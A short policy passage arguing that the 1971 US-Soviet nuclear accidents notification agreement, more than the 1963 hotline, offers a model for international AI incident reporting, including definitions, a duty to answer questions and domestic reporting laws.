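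The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents is a better model for AI than the 1963 hotline. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Both governments kept their weapons under tight control, yet they agreed in advance that control could fail and that each would tell the other if it did. A similar agreement on AI would let a government tighten its control over developers and still be able to say that an incident was an accident. It would need a definition of an incident, a duty to answer questions, and domestic laws that make companies report in time, none of which are in the September statements.
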